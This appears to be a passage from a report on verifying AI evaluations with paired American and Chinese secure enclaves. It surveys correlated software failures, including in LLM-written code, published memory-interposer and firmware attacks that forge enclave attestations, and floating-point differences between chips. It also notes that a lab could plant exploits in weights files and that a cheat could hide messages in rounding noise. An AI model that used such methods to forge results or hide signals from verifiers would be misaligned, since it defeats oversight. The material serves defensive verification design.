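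Littlewood and Miller's work implies that separate ownership is not enough to make two chips fail separately. An American and a Chinese design team that went to similar universities, read the same papers and faced the same performance targets would resemble Eckhardt and Lee's two isolated teams. To do better, the designers would have to choose methods with different weaknesses.

All these formulas describe averages over the many programs the teams could have written, but a treaty would use one particular pair of chips. Salako and Strigini stress that one can say very little in advance about any specific pair: the two may have no failures in common, or one may fail every time the other does.

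### What aircraft designers chose

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three different makes of processor. Engineers compiled a single flight program with a different compiler for each make. This protects against a faulty processor design or a compiler error, but not against a mistake in the program, which every processor would repeat. The enclave check has the same structure, because both sides compile one agreed test program for two kinds of chip.

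Salako and Strigini report an argument against writing separate programs for the 777, which was that strict isolation between teams would have hampered communication within the project and could have made the whole system less dependable. They think this poses a false choice between complete isolation and no diversity. When one team finds an error in the specification, telling the other removes a likely cause of joint failure, though it may also spread the first team's way of seeing the problem. The American and Chinese engineers who review the test program face a similar trade-off. They should tell each other about bugs in the source code, but it would be better if they didn't share tools or advice on how to build the hardware it runs on.

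Airbus went further and used diverse programs as well. Bishop describes its flight controls as self-checking pairs, in which one computer monitors another that runs different software. If they disagree by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another takes over. For a given chance that each program is faulty, a pair that stops on disagreement can be up to three times less likely to do something unsafe than three programs that vote, because it goes wrong only when both programs do. But the pair also stops more often, so an aircraft needs spare pairs. The laboratory doesn't need spares because its model can wait for another test.

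Engineers cannot tell from a good safety record how much of a system's reliability came from diversity. American regulators in practice allow a critical aircraft system no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 4,000 hours a year would need 250 years to fly a billion hours. Knight and Leveson wrote that nobody had shown that N-version programming reaches this level, and that the only evidence they knew of suggested that it did not. Physical redundancy has similar limits. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three redundant parts of a system.

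### Programs written by language models

Language models have made it cheap to write the same program several times. In 2026, two groups tested whether the resulting versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the interceptor experiment with AI in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models through five coding tools, such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case screening, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs; if the programs had failed independently, about 115 such inputs would be expected.

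In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once. In 121 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points form a flat triangle, the circle through the points can be much larger. Programs in different languages and from different tools made this mistake.

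Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of all possible groups of three programs made no mistakes. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. The drop in the average somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very bad program accounts for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures by individual programs. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting was excellent at overruling one bad program but much less effective against mistakes that many programs shared.

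*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a broader set of tasks, using 224 programming problems, twelve models from 2024 and 2025, and five languages. Groups of three programs raised average reliability from 88 to 90 percent, and groups of five raised it to 91 percent. These gains were 43 and 44 percent of what independent failures would have brought. When all three programs came from one model, the share fell to 27 percent. Changing the language or the prompt wording mattered much less than changing the model. Programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

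Chip designers who use language models to write firmware could run into the same problem. If American and Chinese engineers used the same model, or models trained on the same public code, they could introduce the same mistake into both products even if they worked separately. Using different models would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

### How much is a second version worth?

Four of the experiments allow a rough comparison between one program and three that vote:

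| Experiment | Programs | Reduction in average failures from voting |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson's interceptor | 27 | About 18-fold |
| NASA's navigation sensors | 20 | About 4-fold |
| Iowa and Rockwell's flight control | 12 | About 13-fold |
| Ron and colleagues' interceptor, written by AI | 48 | About 3-fold |

The NASA figure comes from Bishop and is based on a statistically unbiased estimate. Knight and Leveson's earlier summary of the same experiment implies a 30-fold reduction, so these numbers depend heavily on the method of calculation. Results also varied widely between the NASA groups. Depending on operating conditions, 60 to 80 percent of the groups suppressed every failure, while about a tenth reduced failures by 20 percent or less.

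There was a gain in every experiment, but it was much smaller than independence would predict wherever researchers made the comparison. If two enclaves each have a 5 percent chance of failing, a planner would therefore do better to put the chance that both fail at around 1.7 percent than at 0.25 percent. The higher figure assumes a correlation of 0.3. That is only an assumption, because these experiments measured programs and not chips, but a correlation of zero has much less support.

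### When someone is looking for the flaw

The interceptor experiments, with students and with AI, drew their inputs at random, but an attacker can search for an input that makes two programs fail together. Two programs that fail together once in a million inputs are fairly safe from accidents, yet anyone who finds that input can defeat them every time. Security against an attacker therefore depends on whether the two programs share a failing input and how hard it is to find. Among the AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues tested, at least 154 of the 1,128 possible pairs, or about 14 percent, shared one.

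Designers can sometimes rule out such an input. N-Variant Systems, one of the precedents for Cankaya's auditing environment, does this by deliberately giving two variants of a program different weaknesses. In one scheme, every valid memory address begins with a 0 in the first variant and with a 1 in the second. An attacker who wants to hijack a program often has to supply the address of the code it should run next. Both variants receive the same input, so any address the attacker sends is invalid in at least one of them. That variant crashes, and a monitor then stops the system. The defence works even if the attacker knows exactly how it is designed. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the designers have made the covariance as negative as it can be for this kind of attack.

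The laboratory's test could use the same idea. The laboratory supplies the weights file that both enclaves load, so it could hide code in the file that exploits a bug in the shared test program and makes both enclaves report 140. If the two sides compiled the program with separate ranges of memory addresses, a file that relied on a fixed address could not take over both enclaves. The published hash $h_W$ would prevent the laboratory from sending a different file to each enclave.

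The guarantee covers only attacks that need such an address. A bug that made the test program mark answers wrongly would affect both variants, because it doesn't depend on where the code sits in memory. Diversity protects against an attack only if the variants differ in something the attack depends on. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (2011) describes related work in aviation, where engineers used diverse redundancy to tolerate security flaws in off-the-shelf operating systems.

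A state can also defeat the scheme by attacking each enclave separately. It might use the vendor's keys against the American chip and a probe on the circuit board against the Chinese one. The method in N-Variant Systems doesn't protect against this, because the two machines no longer receive the same input.

Eckhardt and Lee's arithmetic still applies to separate attacks if attackers replace inputs. Suppose nine attackers in ten are weak and have a 1 percent chance of breaking any given enclave, while the tenth is strong and has a 41 percent chance. The average chance of breaking an enclave is again 5 percent, and the chance that a randomly chosen attacker breaks both enclaves is again 1.7 percent. But the parties to a treaty already know they face a strong attacker, whose chance of breaking both is about 17 percent even if the two attempts are independent.

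The American agency in the running example is in an even better position because it controls the American enclave through the vendor. Then $p_1 = 1$, the covariance is zero, and the chance of a forged match is $p_2$, the chance of breaking the Chinese enclave. A backdoor planted by the American vendor would not help it break the Chinese enclave, since a Chinese company that designed its own chip would have no reason to include it. But the agency can also use the original designs to look for accidental flaws in American chips, then try to exploit the same flaws in the Chinese chip. The more the two designs have in common, the higher $p_2$ becomes.

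## How much do American and Chinese enclaves have in common?

Among the Chinese chips that could supply the second enclave, Hygon's processors are the most closely related to American ones, because they descend from an AMD design. Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Phytium's processors use the Arm instruction set and have much less in common with Intel's and AMD's. But nearly all servers use similar memory modules and much of the same software. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that a cheap device on the memory bus could defeat both Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

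### What each side could bring

Intel sells two kinds of enclave. SGX protects a single application, and TDX protects a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. Gloria Z notes that early enclaves such as SGX and Arm's TrustZone had little memory and needed specially written software, while a protected virtual machine runs ordinary programs. Intel has since enlarged SGX for servers, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says the aim was to raise its encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

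Amazon's Nitro, by contrast, relies on Amazon's own virtualisation software for isolation and does not encrypt memory, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation, and an Amazon insider with physical access could get around the protection. Nitro is therefore a poor fit for a guarded room at the laboratory, where neither side wants to trust whoever runs the machine.

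Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends a processor's enclave to the accelerator by encrypting the traffic between the two chips.

Hygon's China Secure Virtualization (CSV) has gone through three generations. The first encrypts each virtual machine's memory with the Chinese cipher SM4, as the Hygon developer wojiaohanliyang (2024) explains in *1st patchset for CSV3*. The second also encrypts the processor's working state. The third, CSV3, arrived with the Hygon 5 processor and stops the host's operating system from reading or writing the virtual machine's memory. Attestation for CSV3 is fairly new. The same developer was still adding support for it to one Chinese version of Linux in December 2024, in *Support attestation in Hygon CSV3 Guest*.

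Kunpeng and Phytium processors can use TrustZone, which divides a chip's memory into a normal world and a secure world. TrustZone keeps normal software out of the secure world but doesn't require encryption, so the chipmaker has to add it separately.

| Enclave | Side | What it protects | Memory encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | US | One application | Yes |
| Intel TDX | US | A virtual machine | Yes |
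| AMD SEV-SNP | US | A virtual machine | Yes |
| Amazon Nitro | US | A virtual machine | No |
| Nvidia confidential computing | US | Work on an accelerator | Encrypts the link to the processor |
| Hygon CSV3 | China | A virtual machine | Yes |
| TrustZone on Kunpeng or Phytium | China | A secure world | Depends on the chip |

### If the Chinese accelerator has no enclave

A frontier model needs accelerators, and the Chinese ones are harder to place in this table. Hygon's DCU accelerators sign attestations, but a signature shows only which chip produced it, not whether that chip encrypts its traffic or keeps the machine's owner out of its memory. The same questions apply to Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Unless engineers from both countries can confirm these protections on the exact chip they plan to use, they should treat it as having no enclave.

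The test could still go ahead. The laboratory already has to assume that the Chinese machine can read the weights, so it loses little. China loses more, because the laboratory's staff could tamper with an unprotected accelerator and change its answers. To protect against this, China could keep guards beside the machine, and it could also have the enclave on the Chinese processor check the accelerator's work.

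Most of the work in running a language model consists of multiplying matrices, and checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. Suppose the accelerator multiplies an $n \times n$ matrix of weights, $W$, by a matrix $X$ with $b$ columns of inputs, and returns $Y$. The enclave then picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether

$W(Xr) = Yr$

This method, which the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, takes about $n^2 + 2nb$ multiplications instead of $n^2 b$. With $n$ = 8,192 and $b$ = 1,000, that is about 800 times fewer. A false $Y$ has at most a one-in-two chance of passing one test. Twenty tests would miss a false result less than once in a million times, and would still take about 40 times fewer multiplications than redoing the calculation. The enclave has to keep $r$ secret until the accelerator has returned $Y$. It also has to allow for the accelerator's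 rounding, so very small changes could go undetected.

### Hygon's AMD ancestry

Phoronix's *Linux Now Mitigating Hygon CPUs For Inception/SRSO Vulnerability* traces Hygon's processors to Zen 1, the first generation of AMD's Zen design, which Hygon obtained through a joint venture between AMD and Chinese partners. The US government put Hygon on its export blacklist in June 2019, so Hygon should not have received AMD's later designs through that venture.

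The two companies' enclaves also have similar software interfaces. The Hygon developer describes the first CSV's interface as compatible with AMD's SEV, and CSV2's as compatible with SEV-ES, AMD's second version. To check whether an AMD processor supports SEV, a program calls the processor's function 0x8000001f and reads bit 1 of the result, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*. Jiang explains in *Add HYGON secure virtualization description* that the same bit of the same function indicates CSV on a Hygon processor.

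Shared flaws are better evidence that two enclaves have the same circuits than a compatible interface is. A company might copy an interface onto different circuits so that existing software will run, but nobody would copy flaws on purpose.

The Linux kernel keeps a list of processors that need protection against known flaws. Several of the flaws involve speculative execution, in which a processor guesses what it will have to do next and starts early. Wrong guesses can leave traces that expose secret data. In September 2023 a Hygon engineer, Wen, in *Add SRSO mitigation for Hygon processors*, added a flaw called SRSO to Hygon's entry, on the grounds that it "exists on Hygon processors too". After the change, the list showed the following flaws for three processor families:

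| Processor family | RETBLEED | SMT_RSB | SRSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 0x17 (Zen 1 and Zen 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hygon 0x18 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AMD 0x19 (Zen 3 and Zen 4) | No | No | Yes |

On these three flaws, Hygon's chips match AMD's older family exactly, while AMD's own newer family doesn't.

Of the three, SMT_RSB is the strongest evidence of a shared design. The Linux kernel document *Cross-Thread Return Address Predictions* lists only AMD family 17h and Hygon family 18h as vulnerable. A core in these chips can run two threads, or streams of instructions, at once, each with its own 16-entry list of predicted return addresses. If one thread goes idle, the other gets all 32 entries and may use predictions that the idle thread left behind. Two teams working separately would be unlikely to design the same small structure with the same fault, though they could make the same broad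 mistake. The document identifies vulnerable chips only by family, however, so it doesn't show how much of the old design remains in Hygon's newest chips.

The history of the SRSO fix also shows how an attacker could use the link between AMD's and Hygon's designs. The flaw became public in August 2023, and the Hygon patch followed in September. The patch changed one line so that Linux would apply the protection AMD's engineers had already written, and an AMD engineer approved it. Phoronix had assumed that Hygon's chips were affected and was surprised that the fix took so long. Before the patch, anyone who knew where Hygon's design came from could have read AMD's bulletin and tried the same attack on a Hygon machine.

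Another flaw, VMSCAPE, also affects processors outside this family. The Linux kernel documentation page *VMSCAPE* lists Intel processors, all of AMD's Zen families and Hygon's family 0x18. The list shows where Linux applies a fix, and researchers have not necessarily attacked every chip on it. Ubuntu lists 19 Intel designs in its own version but notes that the researchers evaluated only two Intel families.

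These flaws leak data, which matters most for the laboratory's weights and China's questions. They wouldn't directly let anyone sign a false score, because both companies' chips manage keys in a separate security processor. A flaw that Hygon's security processor had inherited from AMD's would be far more serious for the match rule.

### What a different instruction set leaves in common

Choosing a Kunpeng or Phytium processor instead of a Hygon one avoids a design derived from AMD's. Their makers design their own Arm-compatible cores, so a flaw in a core that Arm sells won't necessarily appear in theirs. Some American processors, such as Nvidia's Grace and Amazon's Graviton, also use Arm's instruction set, so the American machine should have an Intel or AMD processor.

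Some flaws still cross that boundary. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Branch Target Reuse, a speculative-execution attack that works on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It targets just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs. Many runtimes for WebAssembly, the portable code that Xu and colleagues used to give one program the same identity on two chips, contain such a compiler. The test program could avoid just-in-time compilers by loading only precompiled code.

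American and Chinese chips can also share design tools and factories. Designers in both countries have long used software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA to turn a design into a layout. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, and it made Huawei's Kunpeng 920 and early Ascend chips until American export rules stopped it in 2020. A saboteur at one of these companies could in principle alter both countries' chips. But to get past the check, the altered chips would have to produce the same false score despite having quite different designs, which is much harder than making both fail.

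Software is easier to attack through a common supplier. If both sides built the test program with the same compiler, a malicious compiler could insert the same false score into both versions. American and Chinese engineers wouldn't catch this by comparing hashes of their builds, which would match because both sides had used the bad compiler. To guard against this, they could use unrelated compilers for the American and Chinese chips, much as Boeing did for the processors in its 777.

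The virtual machines also start up in similar ways. Jiang mentions that CSV's security processor encrypts OVMF, an open-source program that boots a virtual machine. Google uses its own version of OVMF for confidential virtual machines on American processors. During startup, the host gives the virtual machine a description of its hardware, written in a format called ACPI, that can contain small programs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes BadAML, an attack in which a malicious host uses these programs to read and change the virtual machine's encrypted memory. Edgeless Systems, a security company, reproduced the attack on SEV-SNP.

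Memory encryption can't stop BadAML, because the virtual machine itself runs the hostile code. The attack exploits how the operating system treats data from the host, so Linux on a Hygon or Arm server may also be vulnerable. The test's designers could prevent the attack by fixing the hardware descriptions in advance and including them in the measurement. TDX's standard boot firmware already measures them if the operator configures it correctly.

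Switching between Chinese vendors doesn't avoid Linux either. Huawei engineers reviewed Hygon's CSV3 code before it entered openEuler's version of the kernel. Both sides can inspect Linux, which makes a deliberate backdoor harder to hide, but an overlooked bug could affect a Hygon machine and an Intel one in the same way.

The match rule also requires both enclaves to run the same grading code and compute the hash of the weights, $h_W$, in the same way. If someone found two sets of weights with the same hash, both enclaves could accept the wrong model. The laboratory could guard against this by publishing two hashes from differently built functions, such as SM3 and the American standard SHA-3. A cheater would then need two sets of weights that have the same hash under both functions.

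### A $159 test of vendor diversity

All the main server enclaves from Intel and AMD encrypt data before it leaves the processor for the separate memory modules. They do this deterministically:

$C = E_k(a, P)$

The ciphertext $C$ depends only on the key $k$, the memory address $a$ and the data $P$. If an enclave writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice, and someone watching the memory bus can learn from the repetition. The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor can decrypt old data correctly without detecting that it is out of date.

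Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that exploit these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module:

| Attack | Made public | Memory type | Equipment cost | Enclaves broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
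| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham built the Battering RAM device, which KU Leuven said gave access to memory that should have stayed protected. It followed BadRAM, an attack that cost about $10 and, according to De Meulemeester's *BadRAM* (2025), broke SEV-SNP's attestation. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but Battering RAM got past them.

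The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks target the keys that sign attestations. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap extracted one from an SGX server. TEE.fail did the same on newer Intel machines whose security status was fully up to date, which let Chuang and colleagues sign any SGX or TDX report. On an AMD machine, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

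They also got past Nvidia's attestation without breaking Nvidia's chip, by presenting an attestation from an accelerator in another computer as their own and running the work with no enclave. An accelerator's report can therefore be trusted only as far as the processor enclave that confirms it. In the laboratory's test, the rule of accepting reports only from chips with recorded identities should cover accelerators as well as processors.

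Both of those attacks only read the memory traffic, while DDRop interferes with it so that the processor keeps using old data. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) calls it the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current cloud servers. *DDRop*, the project's website (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), describes how the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and TDX then signed the forged measurement. The forgery also works in TDX's optional mode with stronger integrity protection, but reading another virtual machine's memory worked only in the default mode.

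Such a forgery is worse for the laboratory's test than a leak, because an agency that could carry it out on the Chinese machine would get a genuine Chinese signature on a program that always prints "140".

The speed of these attacks matters more to a state than their price. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker can install DDRop's device in minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts TEE.fail at about 15 minutes and WireTap at under 45. Inspectors who checked the Chinese machine once a day could miss any of these attacks.

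Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix for the 2025 attacks. SecurityWeek reported that both responded to Battering RAM by saying their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks, though Intel said a memory-encryption feature in some of its processors could add protection. After the next attack, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) listed two more generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, but Intel did not change its position. AMD planned no firmware updates. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change existing chips' memory encryption through an update.

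Intel and AMD compete, and neither copied its enclave from the other, yet both ended up with the same weakness, deterministic encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies it as a root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. According to the same paper, Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. That protection adds heavy overhead on a server with a huge memory, and according to De Meulemeester's slides on BadRAM, Intel, AMD and Arm all abandoned stronger cryptography. The companies faced the same hard problem and made the same compromise, which is how separate teams come to fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

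### Would the attacks work on Chinese chips?

The published attacks targeted Intel and AMD machines, and there seem to be no public tests on Hygon, Kunpeng or Phytium processors. Researchers study American chips far more, so the lack of published attacks on Chinese ones is poor evidence that they are safe.

There are reasons to expect similar attacks to work on Hygon's chips. Hygon encrypts memory with SM4 where AMD uses AES, which would help if someone broke AES. But if Hygon used SM4 in the same deterministic way, the ciphertext would repeat just as it does on AMD's chips. CSV3 adds hardware that blocks other software from the virtual machine's memory, but that hardware can't stop an interposer, which sits outside the chip. In CSV3, as in TDX, trusted firmware controls the tables that record which memory belongs to which virtual machine. DDRop targeted those tables on TDX, and whether CSV3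 would resist the attack depends on how it stores and checks its own.

Before the test, each government could let the other's researchers try all four attacks on spare machines. A Chinese chip that failed could still take part, but only with guards present throughout.

Another, more basic remedy in De Meulemeester's slides is to build the memory into the same package as the processor. Intel, AMD and their customers find this inflexible because it limits how much memory a machine can have. Large AI accelerators are already built this way for speed, so their memory is harder to reach with an interposer than that of the processor beside them.

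### Attacks that stopped at one vendor

The software attacks of 2026 are more encouraging for a two-vendor check. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret seed behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. *Mior* (2026) causes AMD's security processor to leave important memory protections off, so a malicious host can read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* recovers data from inside AMD's processors, including the state of protected virtual machines. *Mior* and *SKYFALL*, which The Hacker News covered together in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), both concern AMD alone.

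All three rely on details of AMD's design, so an Intel enclave would have stopped a forger who depended on them. But three of the four interposer attacks broke both vendors' enclaves, and TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to AMD within a month. Seven attacks are too few for a reliable estimate, and researchers choose their targets for many reasons. Still, the pattern suggests that a second vendor helps more against software attacks than against someone with physical access to the machine.

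It is unclear whether Hygon's processors share Milan's flaws. They could have inherited them only if the flaws already existed in AMD's first Zen generation, and Milan belongs to the third. Mior corrupts the routing on AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the processor, and Zen 1 has an earlier version of that network. But the protections that Mior disables depend on SEV-SNP's table of memory ownership, while CSV3 uses Hygon's own isolation hardware. Hygon's processors may therefore be vulnerable to the first step of the attack but not the second.

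### Which pair shares least?

The table below scores each pair of enclaves on four layers, giving one point for a layer they share and half a point for a layer that is partly similar. It leaves out the memory bus and the test program's source code, which could cause problems for any pair.

| Pair | Core design | Instruction set | Enclave design | Linux inside the enclave | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
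| AMD SEV-SNP and Hygon CSV3 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 3.5 |
| Intel TDX and Hygon CSV3 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | 2.5 |
| Nvidia with Intel TDX, and Hygon DCU with CSV3 | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | 2.5 |
| Intel SGX and Hygon CSV3 | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| AMD SEV-SNP and TrustZone on Kunpeng | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Intel TDX and TrustZone on Kunpeng | No | No | No | No | 0 |

SGX scores lower than TDX when each is paired with the same Hygon chip, because SGX leaves the operating system outside the enclave. TrustZone's secure world usually runs its own small operating system, so a bug in Linux would not directly corrupt both results.

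Intel TDX and TrustZone on Kunpeng are the least related pair available. Replacing Intel with AMD would make the pair slightly more related, because TSMC makes AMD's processors and made older Kunpeng chips, while Intel makes many of its server processors itself. Phytium would work about as well as Kunpeng, but Jinzhao Attest can already verify Kunpeng's reports. The Intel and Kunpeng pair suits a fairly small model that can run on a processor and fit in the secure world's memory.

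For a frontier model, an American machine with Nvidia accelerators and an Intel processor and a Chinese machine with Ascend accelerators and a Kunpeng processor would probably have the least in common. Using this pair depends on whether both sides can confirm Ascend's protections. If they can't, the Chinese machine could use Hygon's DCU and CSV3, which at least come with attestations that an American verifier can check. The American machine should then use Intel's processor rather than AMD's.

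## Why would two honest chips give different results?

The less an American and a Chinese chip have in common, the harder it is to break both in the same way. But unrelated chips also disagree more often when nobody has tampered with either, because they round numbers differently. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000 + 4 + 4. It can get two different answers without making a mistake, depending on the order in which it adds the numbers. If it works from left to right, it gets 1004 and rounds to 1000, then gets 1004 again and rounds to 1000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008 and rounds to 1010.

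AI chips round binary numbers after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only 128 steps between 1 and 2. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016 and 0.0027 to 1 in this format. If the two numbers are added to 1 one at a time, each is rounded away and the total stays at 1. If they are first added to each other, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to the next step, 1.0078. FP32, a 32-bit format, has about eight million steps over the same range, and both orders give the same result in this example.

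A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices. Each number in the result is a sum of products,

$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k x_k$

where the $w_k$ are weights, the $x_k$ are inputs and $K$ is often several thousand. A model with 8 billion weights calculates roughly two million such sums for every token. On paper the order of addition makes no difference, but on a chip it does, and both the hardware and the software affect that order.

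### The order built into the chip

AI accelerators contain matrix units, circuits that add several products at once in a fixed pattern. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that Nvidia's A100 adds eight BF16 products to the running total in one step. It lines up all nine numbers with the largest and cuts off any digits that fall outside a fixed window. Tests with carefully chosen numbers in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026) showed that AMD's MI100 instead adds only two BF16 products at a time, keeps every digit during the addition, and then rounds to the nearest value.

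Chipmakers do not document these details, and outsiders can get them wrong. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that an existing model of the matrix unit in Nvidia's V100 gave different results from the real chip on some inputs. The details also change between generations of one vendor's chips. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small matrix calculation that produces 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on the newer H100.

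In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the disagreement between vendors comes from the matrix units. They ran one matrix multiplication that produces 15,552 results on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210. With each vendor's own software, 14,738 results differed. When they made both chips work through the matrices in the same blocks and order, 15,211 differed. When they bypassed the matrix units and added the products one by one, every result matched.

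They also found a version of 1000 + 4 + 4 in the hardware. On the MI210, they added two tiny products to 1, each half the smallest step FP32 allows above 1. The total rose by one step when the products were next to each other in the sum, but stayed at 1 when they were eight places apart.

No software setting changes how a matrix unit adds. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software control cannot make these units' results agree across devices. The parties can avoid the units, as Fuadi and colleagues did, but the chips get their speed from them.

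Language models also need exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. IEEE 754, the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, specifies exactly how to round a sum or a product but does not fix the results of functions such as exponentials. Nvidia's chips approximate all three operations in hardware, and Cankaya found errors of up to two units in the last binary place. The errors were the same every time on a given type of chip, but another vendor's approximations would probably have different errors.

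### What the software changes

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator. Vendors' libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication, and each splits the sums up differently. Some software times several candidates on the machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same search on three Nvidia chips, and it produced the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. When they repeated the search on one chip, the configuration changed for one of the nine shapes.

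Updating a library can have the same effect. When Cankaya updated CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, from version 11.8 to 12.1, a model's internal values on an A100 changed by 1 to 5 percent. Updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), which compares programs that run the same model, reports that Llama 3.1 8B departed from the reference answer as early as the 12th token when run through Ollama.

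The American and Chinese machines could not run identical software even if both sides wanted them to. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, works on Huawei's Ascend chips through an add-on called vLLM-Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the add-on as a separate codebase that rewrites or overrides substantial parts of vLLM.

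Batch size matters too. Machines usually process several requests together, and a larger batch means larger matrices, for which the library may choose another kernel. In Cankaya's experiments, adding requests to a batch generally changed the numbers for the first one, although what the other requests said never mattered. The effect disappeared for prompts above about 4,000 tokens while the model was reading them, but not while it was writing its answer. (Engineers can also write batch-invariant kernels, which remove the effect at some cost in speed.)

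A large model has to be divided among several chips, and how it is divided affects whether the output can change. If each chip holds complete layers and passes its results to the next, the arithmetic stays the same, and Cankaya got identical output from one, two and four A100s. If each chip holds a slice of every layer, the chips calculate partial sums and combine them, so the number of chips changes the order of addition. An American machine with eight accelerators and a Chinese one with 16 could produce different results for this reason alone.

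Cankaya found that number format and precision had the largest effect, followed by the choice of software for the model's attention layers, the type of chip, and then batch size and layout. For heavily compressed models, the two sides may not share a format. Companies save memory by storing weights in 4 bits each, with a group of weights sharing a scaling factor. Huawei's 4-bit format uses groups of 64 and Nvidia's uses groups of 16, according to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026). The same original weight would often become two different numbers, so the enclaves would start with slightly different models. A signed conversion could prove that both versions came from the laboratory's committed weights, but it would not make them equal.

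Falling back on FP32 is not always possible either. Huawei's older Ascend 910A has no FP32 matrix units, as *SGEMM-cube* (2025) explains, so programmers have to approximate FP32 with 16-bit calculations.

### Random, or only sensitive to conditions?

With every cause so far, the same chip running the same software on the same batch gives the same digits each time. Atomic addition can give different digits from run to run. Many parts of the chip calculate pieces of one sum in parallel, and each adds its piece to the total as soon as it finishes. The order in which they finish can change between runs because it depends on things like memory delays and temperature.

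In June 2026 Cankaya published experiments on how often this happens. They used unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, another popular program, on rented Nvidia accelerators. Repeated runs agreed in every bit when the type of chip, software, number format, layout and batch size were fixed. Under the same conditions, separate A100 cards rented from two companies also agreed in every bit, which suggests that small manufacturing differences do not matter.

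In one test, the same model ran ten times on each of seven Nvidia products, and each product gave identical results every time. The two versions of the A100 matched each other, as did two versions of the H100 and the closely related H200, but every other pair differed. The only true randomness Cankaya found came from atomic additions in some kernels for models whose weights are compressed to integers. Qwen 3 8B, for example, gave repeatable results with one such kernel and varying results with another.

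Nvidia's enclave mode, called confidential computing, does not seem to affect the arithmetic. Cankaya's software emulator of the chips predicted the H100's results exactly for inputs of 250 tokens or more, whether the mode was on or off.

Repeatability mostly helps the laboratory's test, although it also means that a rerun can't resolve a mismatch between honest chips. The parties can rule out random differences by banning kernels that use atomic additions, and they can in principle work out what each chip should produce. If they don't, Cankaya warns, a cheat could hide a message in tiny variations of the output and call them rounding noise.

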